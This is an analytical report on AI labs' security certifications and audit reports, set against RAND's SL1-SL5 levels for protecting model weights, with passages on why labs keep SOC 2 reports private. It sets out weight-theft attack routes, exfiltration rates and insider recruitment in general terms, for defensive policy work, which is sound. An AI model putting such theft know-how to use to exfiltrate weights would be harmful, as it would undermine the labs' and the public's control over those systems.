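Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) puts OpenAI's services at Level 1, based on the cloud questionnaire. OpenAI writes that the registry has "evaluated" these services, but the badge on its page reads "Self-Assessment". Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows that xAI, the developer of Grok, has also filled in the cloud questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025)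 lists only Anthropic's ISO 42001 certification and doesn't describe its scope.

Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced in November 2025 that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach STAR for AI Level 2. According to the CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, companies then needed an ISO 42001 certificate, a completed AI questionnaire and a score from an automated tool that rates the answers. The outside auditor therefore certified the management system, while software rated the answers about controls. The CSA has since added routes through ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and now describes the AI controls as "implemented and assessed". A buyer should therefore ask which route a company took and when.

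The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is also working on controls for much more serious risks. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, funded by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, began in June 2026. The CSA plans pilot audits with real organisations in 2027 and aims to finish the project that December.

### What the labs state

The labs differ a good deal in how much they disclose. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives the period of its latest SOC 2 report, July 2025 to June 2026. The previous report covered January to June 2025, so there is no gap. Anthropic lists its credentials in a help article about its commercial products. Mistral, the French developer, says in its help pages only that it complies with SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001/27701 and that readers can request the reports.

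xAI's case is more confusing. The company's trust page now uses the name SpaceXSI and describes some thirty security practices, such as weekly vulnerability scans and a yearly penetration test of the "production application", without naming a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. But xAI's *Security* page for developers, last updated in May 2026, states that the company is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its Trust Center for details.

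| Lab | Certificates and reports | Stated scope | Auditor named | What people can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2; ISO 27001; ISO 42001; TX-RAMP Level 2 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Schellman, for ISO 42001 | ISO 42001 certificate on its Trust Center; copies of compliance documents on request |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, 27701 and 42001; PCI DSS; FedRAMP Low and Moderate; TX-RAMP Level 2; STAR Level 1 | SOC 2: API and business versions of ChatGPT. ISO 27001: API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. ISO 42001: consumer and business "products and models" | None | ISO 27001 certificate, open to all; SOC 2 report, for customers with an account |
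| Google Cloud | SOC 1, 2 and 3; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, 27701 and 42001; PCI DSS; STAR; FedRAMP High | ISO 42001: Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. FedRAMP High: Gemini in Workspace. Most others: Gemini for Google Cloud | EY CertifyPoint, for several ISO certificates | Several ISO certificates with their scope pages; ISO 42001 certificate through a public database |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | SOC 2 Type 2; STAR self-assessment | SOC 2: none stated. STAR: Grok | None | STAR questionnaire; SOC 2 details only under a confidentiality agreement |
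| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001 and 27701 | None stated | None | Reports on request |

Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese labs are not in the table, and their absence is no evidence about which certificates they hold.

Even a lab's own pages can be inconsistent about scope. OpenAI's security page lists three services as covered by ISO 27001, but its product list of July 2026 also includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and the coding assistant Codex. One page may be older than the other. A customer who needs to be sure can check the certificate, which OpenAI has made public.

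### Whether any stated scope reaches the weights

None of the scope statements in the table mentions model weights, research clusters or training runs. They name products because the labs wrote them for customers. Google Cloud, for example, presents its certificates for Gemini as features of a cloud service. Google's (2025) certificate for hosting French health data lists "Generative AI on Vertex AI", the service through which customers use Google's models, among dozens of databases and developer tools.

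OpenAI's scope for ISO 42001 comes closest, since it includes "models" and OpenAI holds the certificate as both an "AI producer" and an "AI provider". ISO defines a producer as an organization that designs and develops AI systems, so the scope probably covers some of the work of making a model. But ISO 42001 prescribes no particular controls, and the scope statement doesn't show whether the certifier looked at how OpenAI guards the training clusters.

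The Texas certificate describes Claude as a service inside Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". The machines that answer customers must hold a working copy of the weights, but the auditor may not have tested who could copy them. If the aim was to protect customers' conversations, the auditor could have concentrated on whether one customer can read another's data. The description also doesn't specify whether the assessed environment includes the storage from which those machines load the weights, or the clusters where Anthropic trains the next model.

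OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers the confidentiality category, which METR left out of its own report. Model weights would fit that category as trade secrets, but whether OpenAI's auditor treated them that way depends on how OpenAI described its system and its commitments. That description is in the report, which only customers can open.

For all five labs, outsiders don't know whether the audit covered model weights and training. A lab's full SOC 2 report could contain a detailed section on weight storage, or the lab could have excluded its research systems for the same ordinary reasons that METR excluded its developers' sandboxes. A lab could settle the matter by publishing one sentence on whether the audit covered the places where it stores weights and the clusters where it trains models, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

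## What protecting model weights requires, and what the certificates test

Suppose a lab published that sentence, and its auditor had examined every machine that stores model weights. Outsiders would know where the auditor looked, but not whether the controls there could stop a thief, which depends on who the thief is. RAND's 2024 study is still the usual yardstick because, unlike SOC 2 and ISO 27001, it ties particular safeguards to particular kinds of attacker.

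### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A RAND follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions in full.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
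| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised crime, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

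The budgets understate what states can do, because a state service also has legal cover, existing infrastructure and the power to intercept communications. RAND's example is an exploit for the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it against a lab for much less.

The 38 routes in RAND's catalogue include running malicious code on a lab's machines, stealing a login, breaking the software that checks logins, and getting round that software by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. Other routes go through the AI software itself, the radio signals that computers leak, the building, the suppliers or the staff. Thieves got into the retailer Target's network through the heating and air-conditioning system and took the financial details of 110 million customers. An intelligence service that approaches an employee can hide its identity, for example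 by posing as a campaigner for openness if the employee thinks the lab is too secretive.

To sort safeguards into levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely an operation of each class was to succeed by each attack route against an average technology company. RAND then generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. RAND found eight routes that were feasible only for states. A company worried only about criminals can ignore those eight, and RAND suspects that many do.

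The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, not on counts of successful attacks against labs at each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording reflects this. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, whereas somebody could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most.

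### What each level demands

A lab reaches SL1 mostly by using modern cloud services and configuring them sensibly. It encrypts its weights, logs who opens them, requires a second factor at login for sensitive systems, and installs updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. At SL2 it also keeps weights off laptops, checks its network for stray copies, gives staff hardware security keys, and hires an outside firm to attempt a break-in. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

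Under SL3, nobody may read the weights directly outside an isolated room, not even people with permission to use them. Researchers instead work through software that lets them run or adjust the model without copying it. Such software is hard to write because even a harmless-looking function that returns one weight at a time would return the whole model if somebody ran it a trillion times. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings fail RAND's test because they need full access.

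RAND also limits how many people have each kind of access at SL3. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with limited output. At most 50 may work in the isolated room, and at most 20 may make copies. The lab checks every employee's background and screens those with access to weights again every six months. It maintains two security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, and it pays an elite outside team to attack them. The team gets the lab's designs, its code and an employee's login.

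RAND suggests limiting each researcher who runs their own code to 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to steal a 1-terabyte model. RAND gives 50 as a possible cap on the number of accounts, and 50 researchers acting together would need 20 months.

At SL4, RAND no longer accepts software alone for the critical protections. The limit on outgoing data has to be physical, such as a cable that cannot carry data any faster, and cover every network connection out of the protected installation. RAND suggests a cap of about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. At that rate, copying out the full terabyte would take 20 years, compared with nine days under the 10-megabit limit in the earlier example.

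The real margin is smaller, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Models still work reasonably well at four bits per weight, which halves the data to steal if the lab stores them at eight, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Together, these would cut the 20 years to two and a half. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

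The cap also limits how much text a lab can serve. Thirteen kilobits per second is roughly 400 tokens of text per second, which all the customers of one protected installation would have to share. A lab could run many installations, each with its own cap, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this safeguard. Some thought it an excellent tool that hardly disturbs legitimate work, and others thought it ineffective and unworkable.

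They agreed much more about confidential computing, another SL4 measure. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment can read them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a region that the rest of the machine cannot inspect, and the code in that region returns only the model's answers. In 2024 RAND thought the technique was feasible in the near term but not ready for production, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware.

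SL4 adds about 40 measures. One is to implement the controls of FedRAMP High, the top level of the most demanding scheme in the previous section. Others include a security team of about 100 people and four independent layers of security.

At SL5 a lab keeps its weights on a completely isolated network, or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot release the weights. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, and several people have to approve every transfer. Nobody works with the system alone, armed guards protect the site, and the number of independent security layers rises to eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It knew of no existing tamper-proof device of this kind.

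### The draft standard for SL5, and other later work

Since then, several groups have tried to make SL5 possible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, proposed a national programme to get there. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of lab decision-makers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security figures who are writing a standard. A first draft appeared in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. They acknowledge contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though the people acknowledged do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

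The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting. Its central idea is the "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single building that sits inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Researchers, and AI models that run experiments for them, can try things out in the larger network. Inside the enclave, machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave the enclave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft lists as an open question whether this restriction would make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres.

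The network has no public part, so the design suits a lab that uses its best model only internally, for AI research, which the paper calls a primary use case. A lab that also wanted to serve that model to millions of customers would still need something like RAND's special devices.

Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet either. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of their isolation, and that chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack. Labs have to press their suppliers early, because new security features take years to develop. The draft also sorts employees into five tiers with increasingly deep checks, but calls it doubtful that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents without government help.

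RAND's 2026 follow-up extends the scale to research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that most routes to weights also lead to a lab's methods, and added six more, including surveillance and looking over someone's shoulder. They now use separate scales for weights and methods. A lab could reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods, so a lab that claims to be "at SL3" should specify whether it means its weights or its methods.

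### The safeguards beside the audit criteria

Guidance for AI developers tends to start from US government standards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends protecting unreleased weights with the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or with NIST's baseline for high-impact systems. It refers readers to tables that match NIST's controls with approximate equivalents in ISO 27001. Such tables show which controls cover the same subject, but not whether they are equally strict. For example, two standards can both cover suppliers even if one calls for a questionnaire and the other for an inspection of the chips.

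In the comparison below, "requires" means a company cannot pass without some safeguard of that kind. "Permits" means the company may choose the safeguard, and the auditor can then check it. "Silent" means neither the criteria nor the annex addresses the matter, though a lab may add it. Most entries in the last column are "permits" because a company can leave out any control in ISO 27001's annex if it gives reasons.

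| Safeguard | Example from RAND | SOC 2 (security) | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people with access to weights | SL3: at most 20 can make copies | Requires limits on access; silent on how many people | Permits; the annex covers access rights but gives no number |
| Limits on outgoing data | SL4: physical cap, about 5% of the weights' size a year | Requires control over who may move data out; silent on volume | Permits; the annex covers data leakage but gives no rate |
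| Weights encrypted while in use | SL4: confidential computing | Silent | Silent; the annex covers encryption in general |
| Insider vetting | SL3: checks for all staff, new screening every six months for some | Permits background checks; silent on repeating them | Permits; the annex covers screening, with no fixed interval |
| Supply-chain checks | SL3: suppliers with access as secure as the lab itself | Requires management of supplier risk; permits any depth | Permits; the annex covers suppliers of technology |
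| Isolated network for weights | SL5: no outside connections, with rare exceptions | Permits | Permits; the annex covers separating networks |
| Attack tests aimed at the weights | SL3: elite outside team with an employee's login | Permits penetration tests | Permits security tests |
| Independent security layers | SL3: two; SL4: four; SL5: eight | Silent | Silent |

Even where SOC 2 requires a control, it specifies the goal but not how strong the control must be. CC6.7, the criterion on outgoing data, requires a company to restrict the movement of information to authorised people and processes and to protect it in transit. An authorised engineer could copy a terabyte of weights to another data centre without violating it. RAND's cap would stop that engineer, as well as a thief using the engineer's login.

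### Why a weakly protected lab can pass

The criteria are general because they have to fit payroll companies, hospitals and AI labs. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that applying them "requires judgment". An auditor could find the controls suitable both at a lab that lets 400 people copy its weights and at one that lets 20, if both labs approve and review each person's access.

The auditor also measures controls against the company's own commitments, which at a lab are mainly promises to customers, such as keeping their conversations confidential and deleting their files on time. Customers have little reason to negotiate a clause about preventing a foreign intelligence service from copying the model. If the lab hasn't made that promise anywhere, the auditor has no such commitment to measure its controls against.

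An auditor's tests also differ from an attack, because the auditor checks a list of approvals and a thief looks for a way to reach the weights without approval. At SL4, RAND would have the lab search as a thief does. The lab would run software beside the weights that continually tries to send itself out to the internet, and would ask a team to start from the server that holds the weights and find a way out. The team would test each security layer separately, and RAND would count the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole.

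A stricter list would not by itself remove the company's discretion. The SL5 draft gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attackers the lab is defending against. Two labs could therefore follow the draft and choose very different limits. The draft also has the lab's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, accredit the secure building.

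### What ordinary controls do stop

A defender of SOC 2 can reply that most thieves use ordinary methods. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several routes feasible even for amateurs: exposed passwords and keys, misconfigured systems, former employees, phishing, and compromised third-party software. These work mainly because someone at the target forgot or neglected something. Audits are quite good at finding forgotten tasks, such as a former employee's account that nobody closed.

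RAND's examples support this. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware earned $5.9 million by 2018 by exploiting flaws that defenders had known about since 2010 to 2012. The theft from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. Regular updates would have prevented much of this. But the LastPass flaw was in media software on an employee's personal computer, the kind of machine a company might leave outside its system boundary.

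The levels are also cumulative, so a lab must have the SL1 and SL2 measures in place to reach SL3. Many of those measures, such as access logs, staff training, supplier reviews and incident plans, appear in ordinary SOC 2 reports. A later RAND list of controls for model weights includes encrypting them and restricting access by role, both of which an ordinary auditor can check. A lab that fails to remove former employees' accounts is unlikely to defend well against spies.

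A lab can also choose to include its weights. According to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023), an examination can cover a whole organisation or one part of it. A lab could describe its training clusters as part of the system, promise customers that it will protect the weights, and list a physical cap on outgoing data as one of its controls. The accountant would then have to test the cap. The table above therefore shows the minimum that a clean report guarantees. A particular lab's report may contain much more, but someone who knows only that the report exists can't assume more than the minimum.

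### How much a clean report should change one's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a clean SOC 2 report may indicate about whether a lab reaches SL3. Suppose that 20% of labs reach SL3, that 98% of those would get a clean report, and that 90% of the others would too, because their ordinary controls work well enough.

Out of 1,000 such labs, 200 reach SL3, and 196 of them get a clean report. Of the remaining 800, 720 do. That makes 916 clean reports, and 196 of these, or about 21%, belong to labs at SL3. In the notation of Bayes' theorem:

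P(SL3 | clean) = (0.98 × 0.20) / (0.98 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.214

An outsider should put the chance that the lab reaches SL3 at 20% before hearing of the report and at about 21% afterwards. The report may be entirely accurate, but nearly every lab passes, whether or not it reaches SL3.

Each clean report multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.98 to 0.90, which is only about 1.09. Five certificates of the same kind would raise an estimate of 20% to about 28% if they were wholly independent. In practice they would raise it less, because the auditors examine many of the same systems and often the same documents.

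Learning that a lab lacks a clean report would be more informative. In this example, only four of the 84 labs without one are at SL3, so the chance that a lab is at SL3 falls from 20% to about 5%. But outsiders may never learn that a lab lacks a clean report, since it can "have a SOC 2 report" without a clean opinion.

A clean report can be much better evidence of something more modest, such as sound basic security. Suppose that 80% of labs have sound basic security, and that 95% of those labs and 40% of the others would get a clean report. A clean report then raises the probability that a lab has sound basic security from 80% to about 90%. A business customer worried about ordinary criminals may reasonably find that useful.

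To give stronger evidence that a lab meets SL3, an audit would have to include tests that weakly protected labs often fail. Failing weak labs matters more here than passing every lab that meets SL3. If 80% of labs at SL3 passed such an audit and only 10% of the others did, a pass would raise the chance that a lab is at SL3 from 20% to 67%, even though the audit would wrongly fail one SL3 lab in five.

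A lab could have its audit cover more of what protecting the weights requires. It could name the weights and training clusters in the system description, and replace "authorised access only" with figures an auditor can check, such as how many people can copy the weights and how many gigabytes can leave in a month. It could also have an outside team try to take the weights, and record what access the team had, how long it worked and how far it got. Chips that can prove cryptographically which code they are running might eventually supply some of this evidence.

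RAND would probably be wary of turning its security levels into a certification test. It says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warns that a fixed list can distract a company from its own weaknesses. For example, a lab might cut the number of people with access to 20 and still give them software that leaks the weights. An attack test is a good way to check for such weaknesses, at least at the lower levels. It is much weaker evidence at SL4 and SL5, because no lab can hire a test team with 1,000 people, a billion dollars and several years.

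## Why the reports are kept private

A lab's full SOC 2 report should show whether the auditor examined the machines that store the weights, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made its full report public.

A SOC 2 report's confidentiality can come from a clause that the auditor writes into the report, a contract that the lab asks readers to accept, or the lab's own decision not to publish. People often explain that these reports are private because they are confidential, without distinguishing among the three.

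### The auditor's clause

Although METR published its report online, the auditor's opinion ends with a "Restricted Use" paragraph saying that the report should not be "used by anyone other than the specified parties." Those parties include METR's management, current and prospective users of the platform, business partners, and regulators who know enough to understand the report.

METR doesn't seem to have broken any professional rule, because the accounting standards restrict who should rely on such a report but leave its distribution largely to the client. *AT Section 101*, published by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, contains the standard that governed SOC 2 audits when they were new, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It advises auditors to consider telling clients that restricted reports are not meant for other readers, but says an auditor is "not responsible for controlling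 a client's distribution" of them. The AICPA (2023) has since replaced that standard. The AICPA's *Alert That Restricts the Use of the Auditor’s Written Communication*, which applies to financial audits, takes the same position and adds that an auditor "cannot control" where a report goes after its release.

An auditor who wants more protection can ask for it in the contract. The AICPA lets a financial auditor have the client agree not to pass the report to anyone else, and a SOC 2 auditor could presumably do the same. A lab that had agreed to this would need its auditor's permission to publish the report, but outsiders don't know whether any lab has agreed.

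The same standard lets auditors add readers to the list if those readers confirm in writing that they understand the audit and its criteria. A lab could ask its SOC 2 auditor to add a university or a safety institute.

Accounting firms sometimes describe the restriction more strictly than the standards do. Sensiba's *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report* calls the report unsuitable for public distribution but also tells clients they can share it.

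### The contract that readers accept

Salesforce, a business-software company, offers OpenAI's report for January to June 2025 on its *SOC 2 Report* page, subject to OpenAI's conditions. Anyone who opens the report agrees, for themselves and their employer, to keep it confidential. They may use it only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company, and may show it only to colleagues who need it for that purpose. They need OpenAI's written consent to show it to anyone outside the company and its affiliates. If the law compels them to hand it over, they must warn OpenAI first where they legally can. Salesforce offers Microsoft's report on its Azure OpenAI service under similar terms.

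These terms are much stricter than the auditor's clause, which only warns readers. A customer who discovered that the audit had left out OpenAI's training clusters could not tell a journalist. A safety researcher with a business account would probably break the terms by using the report to study the risk of theft, because that is a different purpose from deciding whether to buy the service.

e-Discovery Team's *OpenAI Adds a Security Portal* (2023) describes how OpenAI's then-new security portal instantly rejected a request because it came from a personal email address. The portal may work differently now, but OpenAI still reserves the audit report for customers.

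### The lab's decision

OpenAI wrote these terms, so it can waive them. The auditor's clause didn't stop METR from making a report public, and it may not have stopped Iterative, a software company. Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2024) is publicly accessible on its web server, though the company may not have intended that. Unless a lab has promised its auditor to keep the report private, the report stays private because the lab prefers that.

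Publishing its report was easier for METR than it would be for a lab. A Type 1 report contains no test results, so METR had no exceptions to reveal. METR also depends on labs trusting it with their secrets, which gives it a good reason to show how it protects them. A lab would risk more by publishing a Type 2 report, and there are several reasonable arguments for keeping one private.

### Whether the details would help a thief

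According to Sensiba, a SOC 2 report contains a detailed description of the system and a list of the company's controls, neither of which a company wants attackers to see. METR's report, for example, names the products METR uses for logins, passwords, device management and background checks. Someone trying to steal METR's credentials could write a convincing fake message from any of the four suppliers.

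In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key remained secret. Many people have to know how a system works, so the enemy will probably find out, but a small group can guard a key and change it if necessary.

Some protections for model weights meet Kerckhoffs's test. A physical cap on outgoing data slows a thief just as much if the thief knows the limit. A lab should keep other details secret because they are more like keys. Examples include an unfixed flaw, the amount of traffic that sets off an alarm, and the names of the 20 people who can copy the weights.

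The legal scholar Peter Swire offers a more general method in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He compares how much releasing a piece of information would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. The case for publishing is strong if release would help defenders a lot and attackers very little, and secrecy makes sense if the reverse is true. If release would help both a lot, the defender can share the information with a selected group. If it would help neither much, the choice hardly matters.

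Swire also explains why secrecy usually works less well on computer networks than on a battlefield. A hidden pit may catch the first soldiers who cross it. Hackers can attack the same firewall thousands of times, learn from each failure and tell each other what they found, so its hidden features don't stay hidden for long.

Weight theft fits this account only partly. Criminals can probe a lab's network as often as they like, but a state may prepare for months and then make a single attempt. If it succeeds, the lab can't get the stolen weights back. A hidden alarm could therefore be very valuable even if it works only once. This is a good argument for keeping the details of alarms and monitoring secret, but a much weaker one for concealing whether an auditor examined the training clusters.

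The current arrangement is also a poor defence against spies. Every customer with an account on OpenAI's portal can read the latest report. An intelligence service could open an account through a front company, or ask an employee of a real customer for a copy. The terms mainly keep out people who respect them, such as researchers and journalists. A lab that worried about spies would leave the most sensitive details out of the report, and some labs may already do so.

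### Whether readers would misunderstand

Accountants say a main reason for restricting a report is that outsiders could misunderstand it, and that risk is real. Suppose two labs publish their results for the same control. Lab A's auditor checked 300 approvals and found three exceptions, while Lab B's checked 25 and found none. The method used earlier for clean samples, extended to allow for three exceptions, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 2.6% for Lab A and 11.3% for Lab B. A newspaper would probably still rank Lab B higher because its auditor found no exceptions.

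Keeping the reports private doesn't prevent misunderstanding, though, because companies advertise them anyway. Stability AI, which develops image-generating models, told customers that its SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports "ensure peace of mind" when they use its tools. People who see only the advertisement can easily assume the audit was broader or tougher than it was. If experts could read the full reports, they could at least correct the worst misunderstandings.

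The difficulty of the material is also a weak reason for secrecy. Company accounts are hard to read too, yet auditors' reports on ordinary financial statements usually carry no restriction, as the PCAOB's *AU Section 532* (withdrawn in 2016) notes. Many investors can't interpret those accounts, but they can consult analysts who can.

The criteria behind a SOC 2 report aren't too obscure for the public either. CPA Academy explains that an auditor should include a warning when the criteria are restrictive, for example when only certain parties can see them, but anyone can obtain the trust services criteria used for SOC 2. *SOC 3 Reports*, from the accounting firm PBMares, explains that auditors also use these criteria for SOC 3, a report meant for the public. A SOC 3 report differs mainly in leaving out the detailed controls and tests, so the profession presumably thinks the public might misread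 those details.

### Auditors and strangers

Auditors also have to think about lawsuits. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 numbered copies of its certificate. The accounts showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the company was insolvent. A lender called Ultramares relied on the certificate, lost money and sued.

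In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants did not owe Ultramares damages for mere negligence, though it allowed a claim of fraud to go to trial. Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried about exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Courts in other states have since adopted different rules. Some let people sue for negligence if the auditor knew that they, or a small group they belonged to, would receive the report. An auditor therefore has good reason to list the intended readers and warn others not to use the report.

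This explains the clause better than the secrecy. The clause remains when a company publishes the report, as it does in METR's copy, so an outsider who relies on the report has been warned. The list of intended readers is also long, since it includes prospective customers. And accounting firms willingly sign SOC 3 reports, which have no such restriction. They must think the legal risk of issuing an opinion to the public is manageable, at least when the report contains less detail.

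### Rivals and lawsuits against the lab

In a 2006 follow-up, Swire treats competition as a separate motive for secrecy, and this motive probably matters to labs. A rival could learn from a SOC 2 report which suppliers a lab uses and how it organises its staff, or quote the report's exceptions to potential customers. After a theft, a lawyer could use an old exception to argue that the lab knew about the weakness and did too little about it.

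Confidentiality only partly protects a lab from lawsuits over its audit report, because a court can order the lab to produce it. It does make a lawsuit harder to start, since people who might sue can't search the report for mistakes beforehand. This helps the lab, but outsiders would want to know about any exception serious enough to matter in court.

A better argument for discretion about exceptions is that publicizing every one might lead managers to press auditors to record fewer. Managers might also word their controls so loosely that almost nothing could count as a failure. The published reports would then look better but contain less, and customers would lose information that they now get privately. This is a reason for a lab to be careful about how it publishes exceptions, but it doesn't justify hiding the auditor's name or the dates of the audit.

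### Why silence proves so little

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed how this kind of secrecy can end even if no law forbids it. Their argument applies when a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it to buyers at no cost.

For example, if labs' security scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no lab published its score, outsiders would guess 50 for each of them. Every lab above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those labs had published, outsiders would realise that the silent labs were below 50 and lower their guess to 25, so the labs above 25 would publish as well. This would continue until practically every lab had published, and outsiders could assume the worst of any lab that stayed silent.

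Labs keep SOC 2 reports private partly because publishing them can do harm, for example by helping an attacker. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing *c* points of reputation, and labs' security scores are spread evenly from zero up. If every lab above a score *t* publishes, outsiders guess *t*/2 for the silent ones. A lab exactly at *t* would gain *t*/2 points by publishing, so it is indifferent when *t*/2 = *c*, or *t* = 2*c*. If the harm equals 10 points, labs below 20 stay silent and the others publish.

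It also fails because a lab's customers can already read the report in private. Publishing would improve the lab's reputation only among people who weren't going to buy anything, and the lab may care less about their opinion. If it values each point of reputation with them at a fraction *w* of a point with customers, the threshold becomes:

*t* = 2*c*/*w*

With *c* = 10 and *w* = 0.2, *t* is 100, so even the best lab gains nothing by publishing. Outsiders then learn nothing from a lab's silence, and their best guess for every lab is still 50. The numbers are invented, but a large downside and a small reward could easily keep well-protected labs from publishing, along with badly protected ones.

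Outsiders should be able to infer more from silence about facts that a lab could publish with almost no downside, such as whether the audit covered the training clusters. If publishing loses the lab one point instead of ten, the threshold falls to 10, and a lab that says nothing looks bad. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as nobody at the lab thinking outsiders would care. A journalist or researcher could test this by sending every lab the same short question. A refusal to answer would be better evidence than missing information on a website.

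### What a lab could publish at little risk

A full SOC 2 report contains many facts, and some are much more dangerous to publish than others.

| What stays private | Why outsiders would want it | Risk of publishing it | A version that would still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Shows whether the audit reached weight storage and training clusters | Low, without machine names or locations | One sentence on each |
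| Carve-outs | Show which suppliers' controls the auditor assumed and did not test | Low for large cloud companies | The suppliers' names and what each one does |
| Exceptions | Show which controls failed | High before repairs, lower afterwards | The number in each broad area, with the number of cases tested |
| Auditor | Lets outsiders look into the firm's experience and record | Very low | The firm's name |
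| Dates | Show how old the evidence is and whether there are gaps | Very low | The period covered and the date of the opinion |

A lab could add whether the opinion was clean, which would tell a thief very little.

OpenAI already publishes the period and categories its SOC 2 report covers, so it evidently considers these details harmless. Labs also sometimes name their suppliers. Anthropic, for example, has announced an expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity. Disclosing whether the auditor examined such a supplier's controls or excluded them would reveal little more.

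Whether to disclose the audit's boundary is a slightly harder question, because a lab that admitted no auditor had examined its research clusters might draw attackers to them. But anyone trying to steal an unreleased model would probably look there first. The lab would mainly be risking embarrassment, which it could avoid by including the clusters in its next audit.

Labs need to take the most care when disclosing exceptions. A lab shouldn't announce that it removes former employees' accounts too slowly while those accounts are still open. A year later, it could report that the auditor had checked 40 former employees' accounts and found two that were removed late, and that both were now closed. A thief could do very little with that information, but it would help outsiders judge how well the lab follows its own rules. The lab should include the number of accounts checked, because readers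 who saw only the number of late removals could make the same mistake as in the comparison between Lab A and Lab B.

### Summaries, registries and redacted reports

A lab that doesn't want to publish its SOC 2 report can commission a SOC 3 report. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023) describes SOC 3 as covering the same subjects in less detail, for anyone to read and pass on. According to PBMares, a SOC 3 report contains the auditor's opinion and management's statement but not the tables of tests. The auditor can often produce both reports from the same work, so a lab that already pays for a SOC 2 Type 2 audit should be able to add a SOC 3 fairly cheaply.

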